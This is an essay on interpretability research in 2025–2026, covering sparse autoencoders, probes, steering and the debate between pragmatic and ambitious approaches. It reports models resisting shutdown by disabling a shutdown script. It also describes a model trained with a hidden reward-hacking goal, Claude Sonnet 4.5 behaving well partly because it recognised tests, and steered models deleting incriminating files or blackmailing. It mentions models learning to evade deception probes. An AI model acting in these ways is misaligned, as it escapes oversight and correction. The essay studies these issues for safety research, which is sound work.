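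Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the 9-billion-weight chat model reached an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent could properly separate even the training examples. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the SAEs' reconstructions to see whether the SAEs had lost relevant information. On the new prompts, these probes scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes on the original activations, so the reconstructions were missing some of what the model represented about harmful intent. This loss does not explain the whole failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have represented irrelevant patterns as clearly as relevant ones.

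SAEs had nevertheless improved the experiment. The researchers noticed from a latent for question marks that all the questions were in the harmless training data. They removed such differences before the comparison, so the SAE had helped the ordinary probe too. They suspected that simpler methods could also have found these errors, given more time.

After these results and similar ones from other teams, Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, but no longer expected them to transform interpretability.

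### What a failed probe can show

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, thought the probing experiments were weaker evidence about SAEs than Smith and colleagues believed. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few of those concepts might not generalize better to new data. In his view, the experiments tested a general hypothesis that classifiers work better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. If that hypothesis is false, the result is evidence against one use of interpretability rather than against SAEs in particular.

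Marks also argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier is not an interpretability method. He considered better performance by such probes to be evidence that some problems do not require interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott had used the harmful-intent result to argue against mechanistic interpretability, but it gives little support to their own alternative if nobody has to understand the direction the probe uses.

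A DeepMind researcher replied that a useful SAE should capture concepts like harmful intent, whatever the reason for its failure. He would have been satisfied if the SAEs had performed almost as well as the ordinary probe, but the gap suggested they had not found the right concepts. This experiment was also only one of several failures that had changed his mind, including attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge.

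Marks's argument is strongest against the claim that the probe results show SAEs to be inaccurate. It does less to defend SAEs as practical tools, since a team monitoring a chatbot for harmful requests can use whichever detector works best. The information lost in the reconstructions also counts against the SAEs themselves, because a perfect decomposition would have kept it.

### Finding what nobody had named

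A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody has to think of the concept first. SAEs do not need labels, and their most convincing successes have come when researchers found something they had not set out to detect.

In a project described by Google DeepMind, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used SAEs to study why models make up facts. They noticed some latents that were active on the names of people and things the model had learned facts about, and others that were active on unfamiliar names. Steering with these latents could make the model invent facts about something unfamiliar instead of answering "I don't know", or claim ignorance in response to a simple question. Researchers could build a dataset and train an ordinary probe to detect this distinction, but only after noticing it.

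Marks and colleagues tested discovery more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a secret goal by training it to exploit flaws in a reward model, an automated grader that companies use to train chatbots. Four teams then tried to identify the goal. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

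The result shows that people with enough access can uncover a hidden goal, but it doesn't show how much SAEs contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. Google DeepMind objects that the training data made the search easier. A small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate semantic search, which finds texts by meaning rather than exact wording. Such documents might not exist if a real model developed a hidden goal. Marks accepted that semantic search was a good baseline in the game, and concluded that training data were easier to understand without interpretability than he and his colleagues had realised.

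### Replies to the negative results

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench's results understated how well SAEs can steer. They selected and labelled latents with their own supervised procedure, and SAEs then steered nearly as well as LoRA on the same benchmark. This suggests that many SAEs contain useful steering directions that their published labels don't identify. Wu and colleagues had also used labelled examples to select latents, but they chose the latents that best detected a concept, and this did not improve steering.

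Jørgensen and Hansen described their work as a partial rebuttal, and two of the original problems remain. LoRA itself had scored well below prompting in AxBench, and a procedure that needs supervision loses part of the SAE's main advantage, which is finding directions without labelled examples.

SAEs have also outperformed simpler methods on some detection tasks. According to Google DeepMind, Nguyen and colleagues found that SAEs made better classifiers for personal data, though not when all the text was in English. The size and variety of a dataset can therefore affect which method works better, and the average over 113 datasets does not rule out useful exceptions.

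Google DeepMind concluded that SAEs are good for discovering unexpected concepts, but that researchers who already know which concept they want to study should build a dataset for it. On this view, a researcher could, for example, first use an SAE to discover that a model distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names, then use a probe or a difference of means to measure and control that distinction.

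Marks thought this division left out an important use, which was addressing problems that researchers know about but have no data to isolate. He attributed only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He and his colleagues had studied a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. In their training data, gender and profession always went together, so no labelled example could separate the two. They inspected the latents that the classifier used, judged which ones concerned gender, and removed them.

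Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. This made Marks less confident that the SAE method would succeed on harder problems, though he still thought few other methods could work without data that separated the two concepts. A stronger test would use an unwanted concept that can't be removed by deleting a few words.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

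In September 2025, Anthropic used both SAEs and simple steering vectors to examine a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it. The model's *System Card* (2025) describes 100 invented scenarios that gave it an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of them, while Sonnet 4.5 took none. But in more than 80 per cent of cases Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario seemed to be a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on detecting that it was being tested.

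Anthropic's researchers used an SAE to compare the finished model with a version from earlier in its training. Latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text had become more active on test scenarios. The researchers then subtracted the directions of ten related latents, including these, while running the model on the scenarios. They also tried four contrastive vectors, each made from a single pair of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

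Subtracting any of these directions made the model mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also made it misbehave more. The highest rates were 8 to 9 per cent of scenarios, and most were between zero and 5 per cent. Ten randomly chosen SAE directions of the same length produced no misaligned actions, so the increase was not just a result of disturbing the network.

Google DeepMind cites this case as evidence for simple methods. It says interpretability researchers raised the measured rate of misalignment from 0 to roughly 8 per cent, and the best direction came from a single pair of prompts. It found the result striking because researchers had put so much work into SAEs, partly hoping to find cleaner directions for concepts like evaluation awareness.

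However, the comparison between the two kinds of direction was not well controlled. Anthropic set all the SAE directions to a common length but let the contrastive vectors vary in length, and it adjusted the steering strength by trial and error. A contrastive vector could therefore have done better partly because it was longer. In a separate set of longer conversations, one SAE latent and one contrastive vector both increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The evidence supports the claim that a simple vector did at least as well as the SAE directions here, but it does not support a general ranking of the two methods. Before any steering, the SAE had also helped to show which concepts had become more active during training.

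Another reason 8 per cent may not be the model's true rate of misalignment is that a direction for evaluation awareness may also contain something related to ethical behaviour. Subtracting it would then make the model less ethical as well as less suspicious of being tested. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because the prompts did not mention good or bad conduct and the latents did not seem to represent it, but could not rule it out. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which was unusual even for misaligned responses.

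The effect also depended on the scenario. Steering produced only one or a few misaligned actions in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and none in a test about financial crimes. Without steering, the latents' activity only weakly predicted whether an earlier version of the model would misbehave. Anthropic concluded that good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness, but that the model had also improved in other ways. Researchers can check such methods on models whose behaviour outside tests is already known. For this purpose, Tim Hua and his collaborators have trained models that act differently under evaluation.

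### Which questions the tests settled

The 2025 comparisons give fairly clear practical advice for concepts that researchers can define and illustrate with examples. A linear probe or a difference of means is usually a better detector than the SAEs of that time, and prompting is the baseline that other steering methods need to outperform. Researchers, including some who had built the SAEs that performed worse, compared the alternatives on common tests and changed their priorities in response to the results, as the rival to Abbott's explanation requires.

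There was no equally good test of SAEs for discovery, where the case for them rests on examples of what they found. A fair comparison would give other researchers the same model and the same amount of time, but only simpler tools such as clustering or reading the model's outputs. The auditing game came closest, but it did not separate the contribution of SAEs from that of the training data.

The tests also left open whether models have a single set of true features and whether better SAEs would find them. Smith and colleagues doubted both, but admitted that it was extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. How much the results mattered to researchers therefore depended on what they had wanted from SAEs. Those who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed. Marks, who had never relied on that hope, thought that if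 interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

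## 2025: The split between ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would choose problems by their usefulness for AI safety. Four days later Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published a defence of the older aim. Researchers call the first position pragmatic interpretability and the second ambitious interpretability. The poor results of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) earlier that year had influenced Nanda's team, but people on both sides had made many of the same arguments in 2023, before those results existed.

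### Demands for usefulness in 2023

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, began a series of posts on interpretability from an engineer's point of view. He argued that researchers should judge a tool by whether it helps fix a real system, and that few tools had met this standard. Nanda's team later thanked him, Shlegeris and others for making its points first.

Six months later, on 17 August, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) attacked Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer. Segerie mainly argued that researchers could probably achieve the same goals better without interpretability. Nanda had suggested, for example, that work like the study of induction heads could help people predict sudden jumps in a model's abilities. Segerie answered that researchers had found the jump linked to induction heads by measuring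 performance during training and asking the model to copy random tokens, and that the heads only explained it afterwards. He also thought that if DeepMind ever announced it had caught a language model being deceptive, it would most likely have done so by ordinary prompting.

Some of Charbel-Raphaël's objections would apply even to much better tools. Olah had hoped that a complete list of features might help to rule out dangerous behaviour. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* replies that a feature is not dangerous by itself, since a model with a feature that responds to guns may only recognise them. Charbel-Raphaël took another argument from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A deceptive model might behave well because that is a good general policy under supervision, and form no plan to seize power until it had the chance. Inspecting the model beforehand would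 not reveal such a plan, just as inspecting a factory cleaning robot would not reveal plans for surviving in a jungle.

Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, objected in the comments that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. He thought interpretability was the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to pursue it. He conceded that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

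The same disagreement came up in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023. One participant wondered whether research needs a carefully worked-out path to its goal or only needs to seem promising. The dialogue also includes a suggestion that researchers explain a behaviour such as refusal or hallucination, then use the explanation to change the behaviour. This is close to what Nanda's team recommended two years later.

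People who agreed that existing work was poor could still disagree about the goal. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Lucius called most published interpretability very bad but thought doing it well was quite feasible. He blamed the assumption that neurons are the basic variables of a network's computation, which he thought the evidence contradicted.

Charbel-Raphaël partly changed his mind after the first large SAEs appeared. In a review of his own post, he admitted they worked better than he had expected and that representation engineering might give people more control over models than he had thought. But he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat the standard methods on a realistic task. He had also become less worried that published interpretability research would help companies build more capable models. Potts sees helping to improve models as a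 point in the field's favour, and says the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. A method can therefore be useful to engineers without improving safety, which was the goal Charbel-Raphaël and Nanda's team cared about.

### Amodei's race

In April 2025, a month after the Google DeepMind team gave SAEs a lower priority, Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* called for much more work on the ambitious programme. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI models that would be very likely to find tendencies to deceive people or seek power, and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems and scan it again, much as doctors use scans before and after a treatment.

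Amodei said he would bet strongly that such a scan would be reliable within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. The scan could then come several years too late, although Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei therefore asked other companies and academics to help speed up interpretability. He also supported restrictions on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of one or two years would let democracies spend some of that time on understanding their models.

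His essay does not fit neatly on either side. He wanted a nearly complete view of a model's concepts and circuits, but he wanted it to diagnose faults, and he acknowledged that a gap remained between having such a view and knowing how to use it. He also thought partial progress would help. Nanda's team thought powerful AI might be only two to five years away. They saw this as a reason to take a different approach, and they especially valued research that could produce useful results within that period.

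### Why Nanda's team changed its aim

Nanda had lowered his expectations for interpretability earlier in 2025. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he treated it as one of several safeguards. Others included having one model read another's reasoning, asking many copies of a model the same question to look for inconsistencies, and setting up situations that tempt a model to reveal bad intentions.

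The December announcement covered how the whole team would work. Its members wanted to help bring about a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They had hoped reverse-engineering would help, but in practice they had concentrated on general understanding. Google DeepMind gives two groups of reasons for the change.

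By 2025, AI models had become more informative to study. They recognised tests, exploited flaws in their training and showed hints of scheming, so researchers could examine behaviour that had once been mostly theoretical. Researchers had also become better at building model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known fault so that they can check whether a method finds it.

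Complete reverse-engineering also still seemed far away. Superposition could spread features across layers as well as within them, and self-repair made it hard to learn much from removing a component. Larger SAEs picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, which suggested that the error contained real information and not just interference. Newer models also reason at length, choose some words at random and use tools over many turns, which complicates their computation. The team suspected that networks contain some clear structure, which drives the main aspects of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It thought that interpretability's successes had come from the clear structure, and it was willing to leave the rest unexplained.

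The team regarded reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and did not claim that ambitious work was useless or should stop. But it thought an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere, and it wanted ambitious projects to meet the same standard as its own by producing results on tasks, not just lower reconstruction errors. The team also considered whether it was "just giving up", and answered that, strictly speaking, it had given up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making AGI go well.

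Nanda was blunter the next day in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He said that pursuing near-complete understanding had been useless in the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a direction from one pair of prompts had been enough. That goes too far, since an SAE had also contributed to Anthropic's analysis. Hendrycks said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and that he had left interpretability out of a 2021 survey of unsolved safety problems.

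### Proxy tasks and time limits

The team starts with a goal that would matter for future AI, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping models from acting differently when people test them. Nobody can work on future models yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on a current model that stands in for the goal. In this example, the task might be to suppress test recognition in a model that already shows it. The researchers then have to check that their intervention suppressed this recognition and did not simply make the model behave worse in some other way.

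A proxy task is good if success on it would convince researchers that they had moved closer to the real goal. It can stop being good when they optimise for it too hard. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang did a project of this kind under the team's supervision. They wanted to control what a model learns from training data whose flaw can't be removed. In their proxy task, every training example contained a misleading cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several failed attempts, they succeeded by identifying directions for unwanted concepts and removing those directions from the model's activations.

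Other projects start from curiosity, and the team recommends a time limit for these. It aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working. Researchers who reach their limit without a task that could confirm their findings may extend it once, but should then move on. They should also start with models and behaviour that resemble what people may face in the future. The team sets a higher standard for projects on very small language models such as GPT-2 small, which the indirect-object study used.

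Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin's work on reasoning models shows how a curiosity-driven project can end in a test. They compared the word-by-word predictions of a reasoning model with those of its base model, the same model before reasoning training. The predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders a step. Yet the base model could reconsider a step fairly well when given the "Wait". They guessed that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. To test this, they had the base model write the answers, used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack, and triggered the backtracking with a steering vector. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

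This example helps answer a later criticism. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have overhead that the simpler methods they compete with lack, so work survives if it raises a score, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. The hybrid model tested an explanation, which would have been just as interesting if a simpler method had achieved the same score. The criticism is more persuasive for projects that promise a better tool, since the team says comparing those with baselines is crucial.

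Some members of the team also had doubts about how far to restrict curiosity. They agreed that the most important discoveries might come from research with no obvious use and that part of the field should do such research, but they disagreed about how much. The team argued for tighter limits on the grounds that researchers enjoy open-ended work and so tend to do too much of it.

### The shutdown-resistance case

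Nanda's team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that do not look inside the model. Its main example is an investigation of why models sometimes resist being shut down.

In the experiment, a model solves a set of math problems on a computer's command line and runs a command to get each new problem. It learns that if it asks for the next problem, the computer will shut it down before it can finish the set, but it can find and disable the shutdown script. Some models did this, sometimes even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, which safety researchers have long feared.

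The team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's most capable models at the time. Methods that use the internals of such a large model take a lot of resources, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. This suggested that Gemini was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. The researchers then changed the prompt to give the shutdown absolute priority. Gemini complied every time, and the researchers ended the investigation.

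Changing the prompt was a useful test because a model's written reasoning may not reflect why it acts. If Gemini had been determined to keep running regardless of its instructions, the clearer prompt should not have worked so well. But the test does not quite establish that the model was confused, because a model that understood both instructions and gave more weight to the mathematics might have behaved the same way.

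The explanation may not apply to every model either. Palisade, another group that studies shutdown resistance, found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. Nanda's team guessed that these models might treat the shutdown script as a coding puzzle, but could not really investigate because OpenAI keeps their weights private. So the simple method worked where the team tried it, and it left unexplained only cases where the team had no access to the model's internals.

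### Using internals and seeking understanding

The shutdown study was meant to explain a model's behaviour but did not use its internals. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 used internals, but mainly to control the model. Nanda's team treats whether to explain or control a model and whether to use its internals as separate choices. The team's table of these choices appears here with examples from its discussion.

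| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| **With the model's internals** | Mechanistic interpretability, such as the discovery that models represent which names they know | "Model internals", such as steering Sonnet 4.5 or using probes to detect misuse |
| **Without the internals** | Black-box interpretability, such as reading the chain of thought | Standard machine learning |

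The team previously worked only in the top left cell. It now works in every cell except the bottom right, and describes this as a move from "mechanistic and interpretability" to "mechanistic or interpretability". It says the wider programme is no longer mechanistic interpretability, the field the team is named after, but considers the name unimportant. By its definition, neither the Sonnet 4.5 case nor the shutdown study counts as mechanistic interpretability.

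This definition of mechanistic interpretability is already much broader than reverse-engineering. It includes SAEs, even though the team says they have too much error to count as reverse-engineering and deal with representations, not mechanisms. The team has also dropped its earlier belief that work with internals is inherently more rigorous. It thinks evidence can mislead whether or not it comes from internals, and that rigour comes from trying to disprove a hypothesis in several ways.

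Abbott's table of quantitative and qualitative research applies one distinction twice, while the Google DeepMind table combines two different distinctions. Researchers can therefore change their position on one of the Google DeepMind distinctions without changing their position on the other.

### Lindsey's middle course

The steering of Sonnet 4.5 was the pragmatic programme's leading example, but the people who did it worked somewhat differently. Jack Lindsey, who leads a team of five at Anthropic, told Nanda's team that his researchers start with an interesting question or behaviour and try many tools until they understand what is happening. Lindsey values an objective task as a final check, but he does not find one particularly helpful during the research and is wary of focusing on it too much.

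According to Google DeepMind, the Sonnet 4.5 work began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. With this steering, it blackmailed people more often in the test scenarios. A task set in advance would not have worked well. If the researchers had searched for the direction that produced the most misconduct, they would have learned little about the model's own tendencies from the resulting rate. If they had only tried to stop the model from mentioning tests, they would have found several directions that did so without increasing blackmail, and would still have needed to explore further.

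Lindsey also supervised a project, led by Christina Lu, on what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two on it without a clear goal before they found a direction that seemed to represent the character. They only later arrived at the practical question of whether holding the model at a high value along this direction would help it resist jailbreaks without making it less capable.

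Nanda's team thinks Lindsey can relax the team's rules because his researchers have unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where much is left to discover. That may be right, but it means the best evidence for pragmatic interpretability supports only part of the programme. The work on Sonnet 4.5 shows that a simple method and partial understanding can be enough, but not that researchers should begin with a proxy task. Lu's project would also have run past the two-week limit.

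### Gao's defence of full understanding

Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* on 5 December. He said in the comments that it was his personal opinion and did not necessarily represent the views of OpenAI's interpretability team. Nanda and Lindsey had both commented on his draft, so the exchange was not hostile.

Gao gave two reasons to seek full understanding even if other methods offer quicker benefits. One is that behaviour can fit several explanations, so it may not show, for example, whether a model is scheming. He compared this to fixing a program. A programmer can add lines that print a few values, rerun it and guess what went wrong. With a debugger, which shows the program's state as it runs, they may immediately notice several false assumptions.

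The other reason is that AGI will probably be very different from current models, and people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. Finding only that a method works is like repairing a program by changing settings until the fault disappears. Gao thought that many pragmatic methods would definitely fail at some point, and that their users were just hoping the methods would last long enough.

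Proxy tasks have a problem because a method's success on Sonnet 4.5 is only indirect evidence of how it will perform on later models. Knowledge of mechanisms does not automatically carry over either. Nanda's team doubted that much of the field's existing work would transfer to a very different kind of AI, but thought the first truly dangerous systems would probably resemble current ones if they arrived soon.

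Gao agreed with Nanda's team that researchers need regular feedback, but thought that ambitious interpretability already had it. He proposed two kinds of measurement:

1. **Feature quality.** Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use the explanation to predict its activations, and put these predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the explanation is good, the model should perform as well as before.
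2. **Circuit faithfulness.** Researchers use causal scrubbing, or a better test of the same kind, to check that a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Again, performance should not fall.

The test of feature quality is stricter than the usual score for SAE labels, which measures only how well predicted and actual activations correlate. Predictions that are always half the true value would correlate perfectly but could still damage the model's performance.

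Gao admitted that every existing method scored exactly zero on the strictest measurements anyone had devised. Researchers therefore have to use weaker measurements and move to stricter ones as their methods improve. This creates a bad incentive, because a result that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test. Shlegeris had given a similar reason why few people used causal scrubbing. Gao's remedy was for the field to value rigour more.

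As evidence of progress, he cited his own team's work on training models with mostly zero weights, whose circuits were far simpler than the one in the indirect-object study. He hoped such work would eventually produce a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which would then help researchers interpret GPT-2. He conceded that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible, but thought the potential benefit justified the bet.

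Nanda's team and Gao wanted different things from a measurement. Gao's tests measure how much of a model an explanation covers. Nanda's team had already been disappointed by one measurement of that general kind, the accuracy of SAE reconstructions. Gao's tests are more demanding because they check the explanations themselves and not just the reconstruction. But they do not establish how complete an explanation has to be before it helps with safety.

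### Whether a weaker ambition is already pragmatic

One commenter on Gao's post asked what he meant by full understanding. If it meant that a person could answer any question about a model, the commenter thought it seemed impossible, because models absorb too much detail from the world for anyone to hold in mind. Even with unlimited time for each question, the person could be certain of an answer only by showing that no hidden structure in the model made it wrong. A weaker goal would be answers that are much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this goal, but thought that self-repair and negative heads made it hard in practice. They also asked why it would still count as ambitious rather than pragmatic.

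Even so, the commenter liked most of the projects that Gao recommended and thought many of them more likely to remain useful for very different AI systems. The commenter suspected that the two of them might not disagree much about what researchers should do. If so, the two labels describe a difference of degree in how much reliability to aim for and how long to wait for it.

A second commenter argued that the difference matters. Many pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then use it to improve the model. Suppose a company has a probe for deception and trains its model until the probe no longer responds. The model may have become honest, or it may now represent deception in a way the probe misses, and the training rewards both outcomes equally. Companies can slow this down by using the probe only to compare training methods. But they are still selecting for models that pass,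 so the commenter thought there was a limit to how useful such methods could be.

The commenter expected ambitious interpretability to have a higher ceiling, because developers who understand a fault can correct its cause. The commenter also thought it might be harder for a model to evade, but gave no evidence. In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël had used the risk of evasion as an argument against interpretability of every kind, quoting a warning from a list of reasons for pessimism about AI that optimising against an interpreted thought also optimises against interpretability. The commenter called the existing ambitious projects promising, but only in the sense that they could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI.

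People also disagreed about which proxy tasks to choose. Some of the simplest methods force a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post pointed out that this trick may work only because it is unfamiliar to current models, and suggested training models to recognize it, then comparing it with methods that use internals. The reply was that a problem in a real model is preferable where a good one exists, because specially trained models may have quirks of their own, though they can be suitable for testing one specific prediction.

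### Ngo and Shah on science and engineering

Ngo had a more basic objection to the pragmatic programme, which he had also made to Charbel-Raphaël in 2023. He thought that asking researchers to plan for impact, follow their comparative advantage and produce results within ten years would steer them away from important discoveries. This time he cited Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them.

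Ngo then widened the complaint to a "generation" of AI safety researchers, including himself. In his view, most of the field no longer tried to solve misaligned AI. Instead, they tested models for dangerous abilities, wrote forecasts or worked on policy, and often seemed to be producing persuasive material for politicians. He thought some older researchers had given up too, but they had once aimed at a fundamental understanding of intelligence and knew what they had abandoned. He worried that the next generation would give up on that goal without ever knowing it was possible. He later clarified that this part of his comment was not mainly about Nanda, whose programme he considered more principled than his other examples.

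Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety research at Google DeepMind and had long discussed these questions with Nanda, replied that many people simply believe modest measures can substantially reduce the risk. He thought the vast majority of progress happens that way. Monitoring a model's chain of thought, or limiting what an untrusted model can do, could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that in advance.

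In response, Ngo divided the work into three kinds. Some mainly influences politics, some uses engineering to make models safer, and some is science, which could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know beforehand that a solution will work. He classed ambitious interpretability as science and pragmatic interpretability as nominally engineering, but he thought the pragmatic kind might turn into political work. For example, a method that stops models from recognising tests could help engineers correct the models' faults, or it could just provide better evidence for convincing politicians and company leaders. Shah accepted the distinction but pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" included much of what most people, including academics, would call science.

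They also disagreed about risk. Ngo thought that work without a principled basis could easily do harm, and he named mechanistic interpretability as one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Shah agreed that any such work might backfire but expected it to reduce the risk on average. He was surprised that Ngo put the chance of disaster below 50 per cent, because many ordinary improvements should be able to affect an uncertain outcome.

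By the end, Ngo and Shah had both withdrawn some of their stronger wording. Ngo regretted saying that everyone had given up, when he meant that they had given up on the most fundamental parts of the problem. Shah accepted that Ngo did not believe that everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. Neither cited the SAE tests, and it is hard to see how those results could have settled whether many modest projects would make AI safer.

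## 2025–2026: What the two approaches have produced

Gao's defence of ambitious interpretability rested partly on work his team at OpenAI had published the month before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which people can follow some circuits down to the individual weight. These circuits are unusually complete, but they come from small models doing simple tasks. Researchers at Anthropic, with more practical aims, built tools that describe a model's activations in words, and used them to examine Claude models before release. Those models are much more capable, but the descriptions often get details wrong.

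### Training a model with few connections

Researchers use SAEs to untangle superposition after training. Gao and colleagues tried to prevent much of it during training instead. In an ordinary transformer, which they call dense, almost every weight is nonzero, so the network can easily spread one concept over many neurons. It has less opportunity to do so if each neuron has only a few connections. Their method has four steps:

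1. Train a transformer on Python code. After every update, keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Begin with all the weights and gradually keep fewer, until about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models.
2. Choose a task with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark.
3. Find the smallest part of the network that can do the task. Give each node (a very small unit, such as one neuron) a switch, and freeze the activation of every switched-off node at its average over ordinary training text. Then adjust the switches to minimise L + ck, where L is the error on the task, k is the number of nodes still on, and c sets how much a small circuit matters.
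4. Count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

Across 20 tasks, the circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text about equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes sharply reduced performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the answer. By comparison, the indirect-object circuit consisted of 26 whole attention heads.

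Another circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens, which gives roughly

d = (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens)

A later head checks whether d is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, one opening bracket gives d = 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model answers correctly. But if a nested list runs to 40 tokens, d falls to 2/40 = 0.05, and the model closes one bracket instead of two. These numbers are made up, but the real model failed on long lists in the same way, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the model close a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it.

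These predictions are good evidence that the explanation is right, but Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, each of which took about a day, and chose them because they looked simple. The main parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the explanation left out had another 1,217. They thought this circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task. They also accepted that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. Their circuits had therefore not yet passed the kind of test that Gao proposed for the whole field a few weeks later.

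A bigger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect anyone to train a leading commercial model this way.

They therefore tried to apply the method to existing models. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one and added "bridges", which translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers called these results preliminary.

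*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applied the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. Zero weights are trivial to explain, so counting them would overstate the result.

### Attribution graphs and parameter decomposition

Anthropic's attribution graphs, from March 2025, apply to commercial models. The researchers first train a network related to the SAE that imitates the model's MLPs using interpretable features. They then graph the features active on a single prompt and estimate how much each contributed to later features and to the output. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), Anthropic's researchers used this method to trace multi-step reasoning, the planning of rhymes and circuits shared between languages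 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one couplet, the model represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line.

Gao and colleagues point out that the original graphs do not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the connections between features are so noisy that researchers need a separate graph for each prompt. A graph may therefore explain one answer without showing what the model will do with the next question. Anthropic researchers later made progress on attention, but Gao and colleagues say that superposition across heads usually kept the resulting circuits from being simple. Gao's team was promoting an alternative, so it had a reason to stress these faults.

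Another group of researchers thinks that the mistake is to start from activations. Lucius Bushnaq, who had argued in 2023 that neurons are the wrong basic variables, worked with Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and others on parameter decomposition. They split a network's weights into a sum of simpler parts,

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

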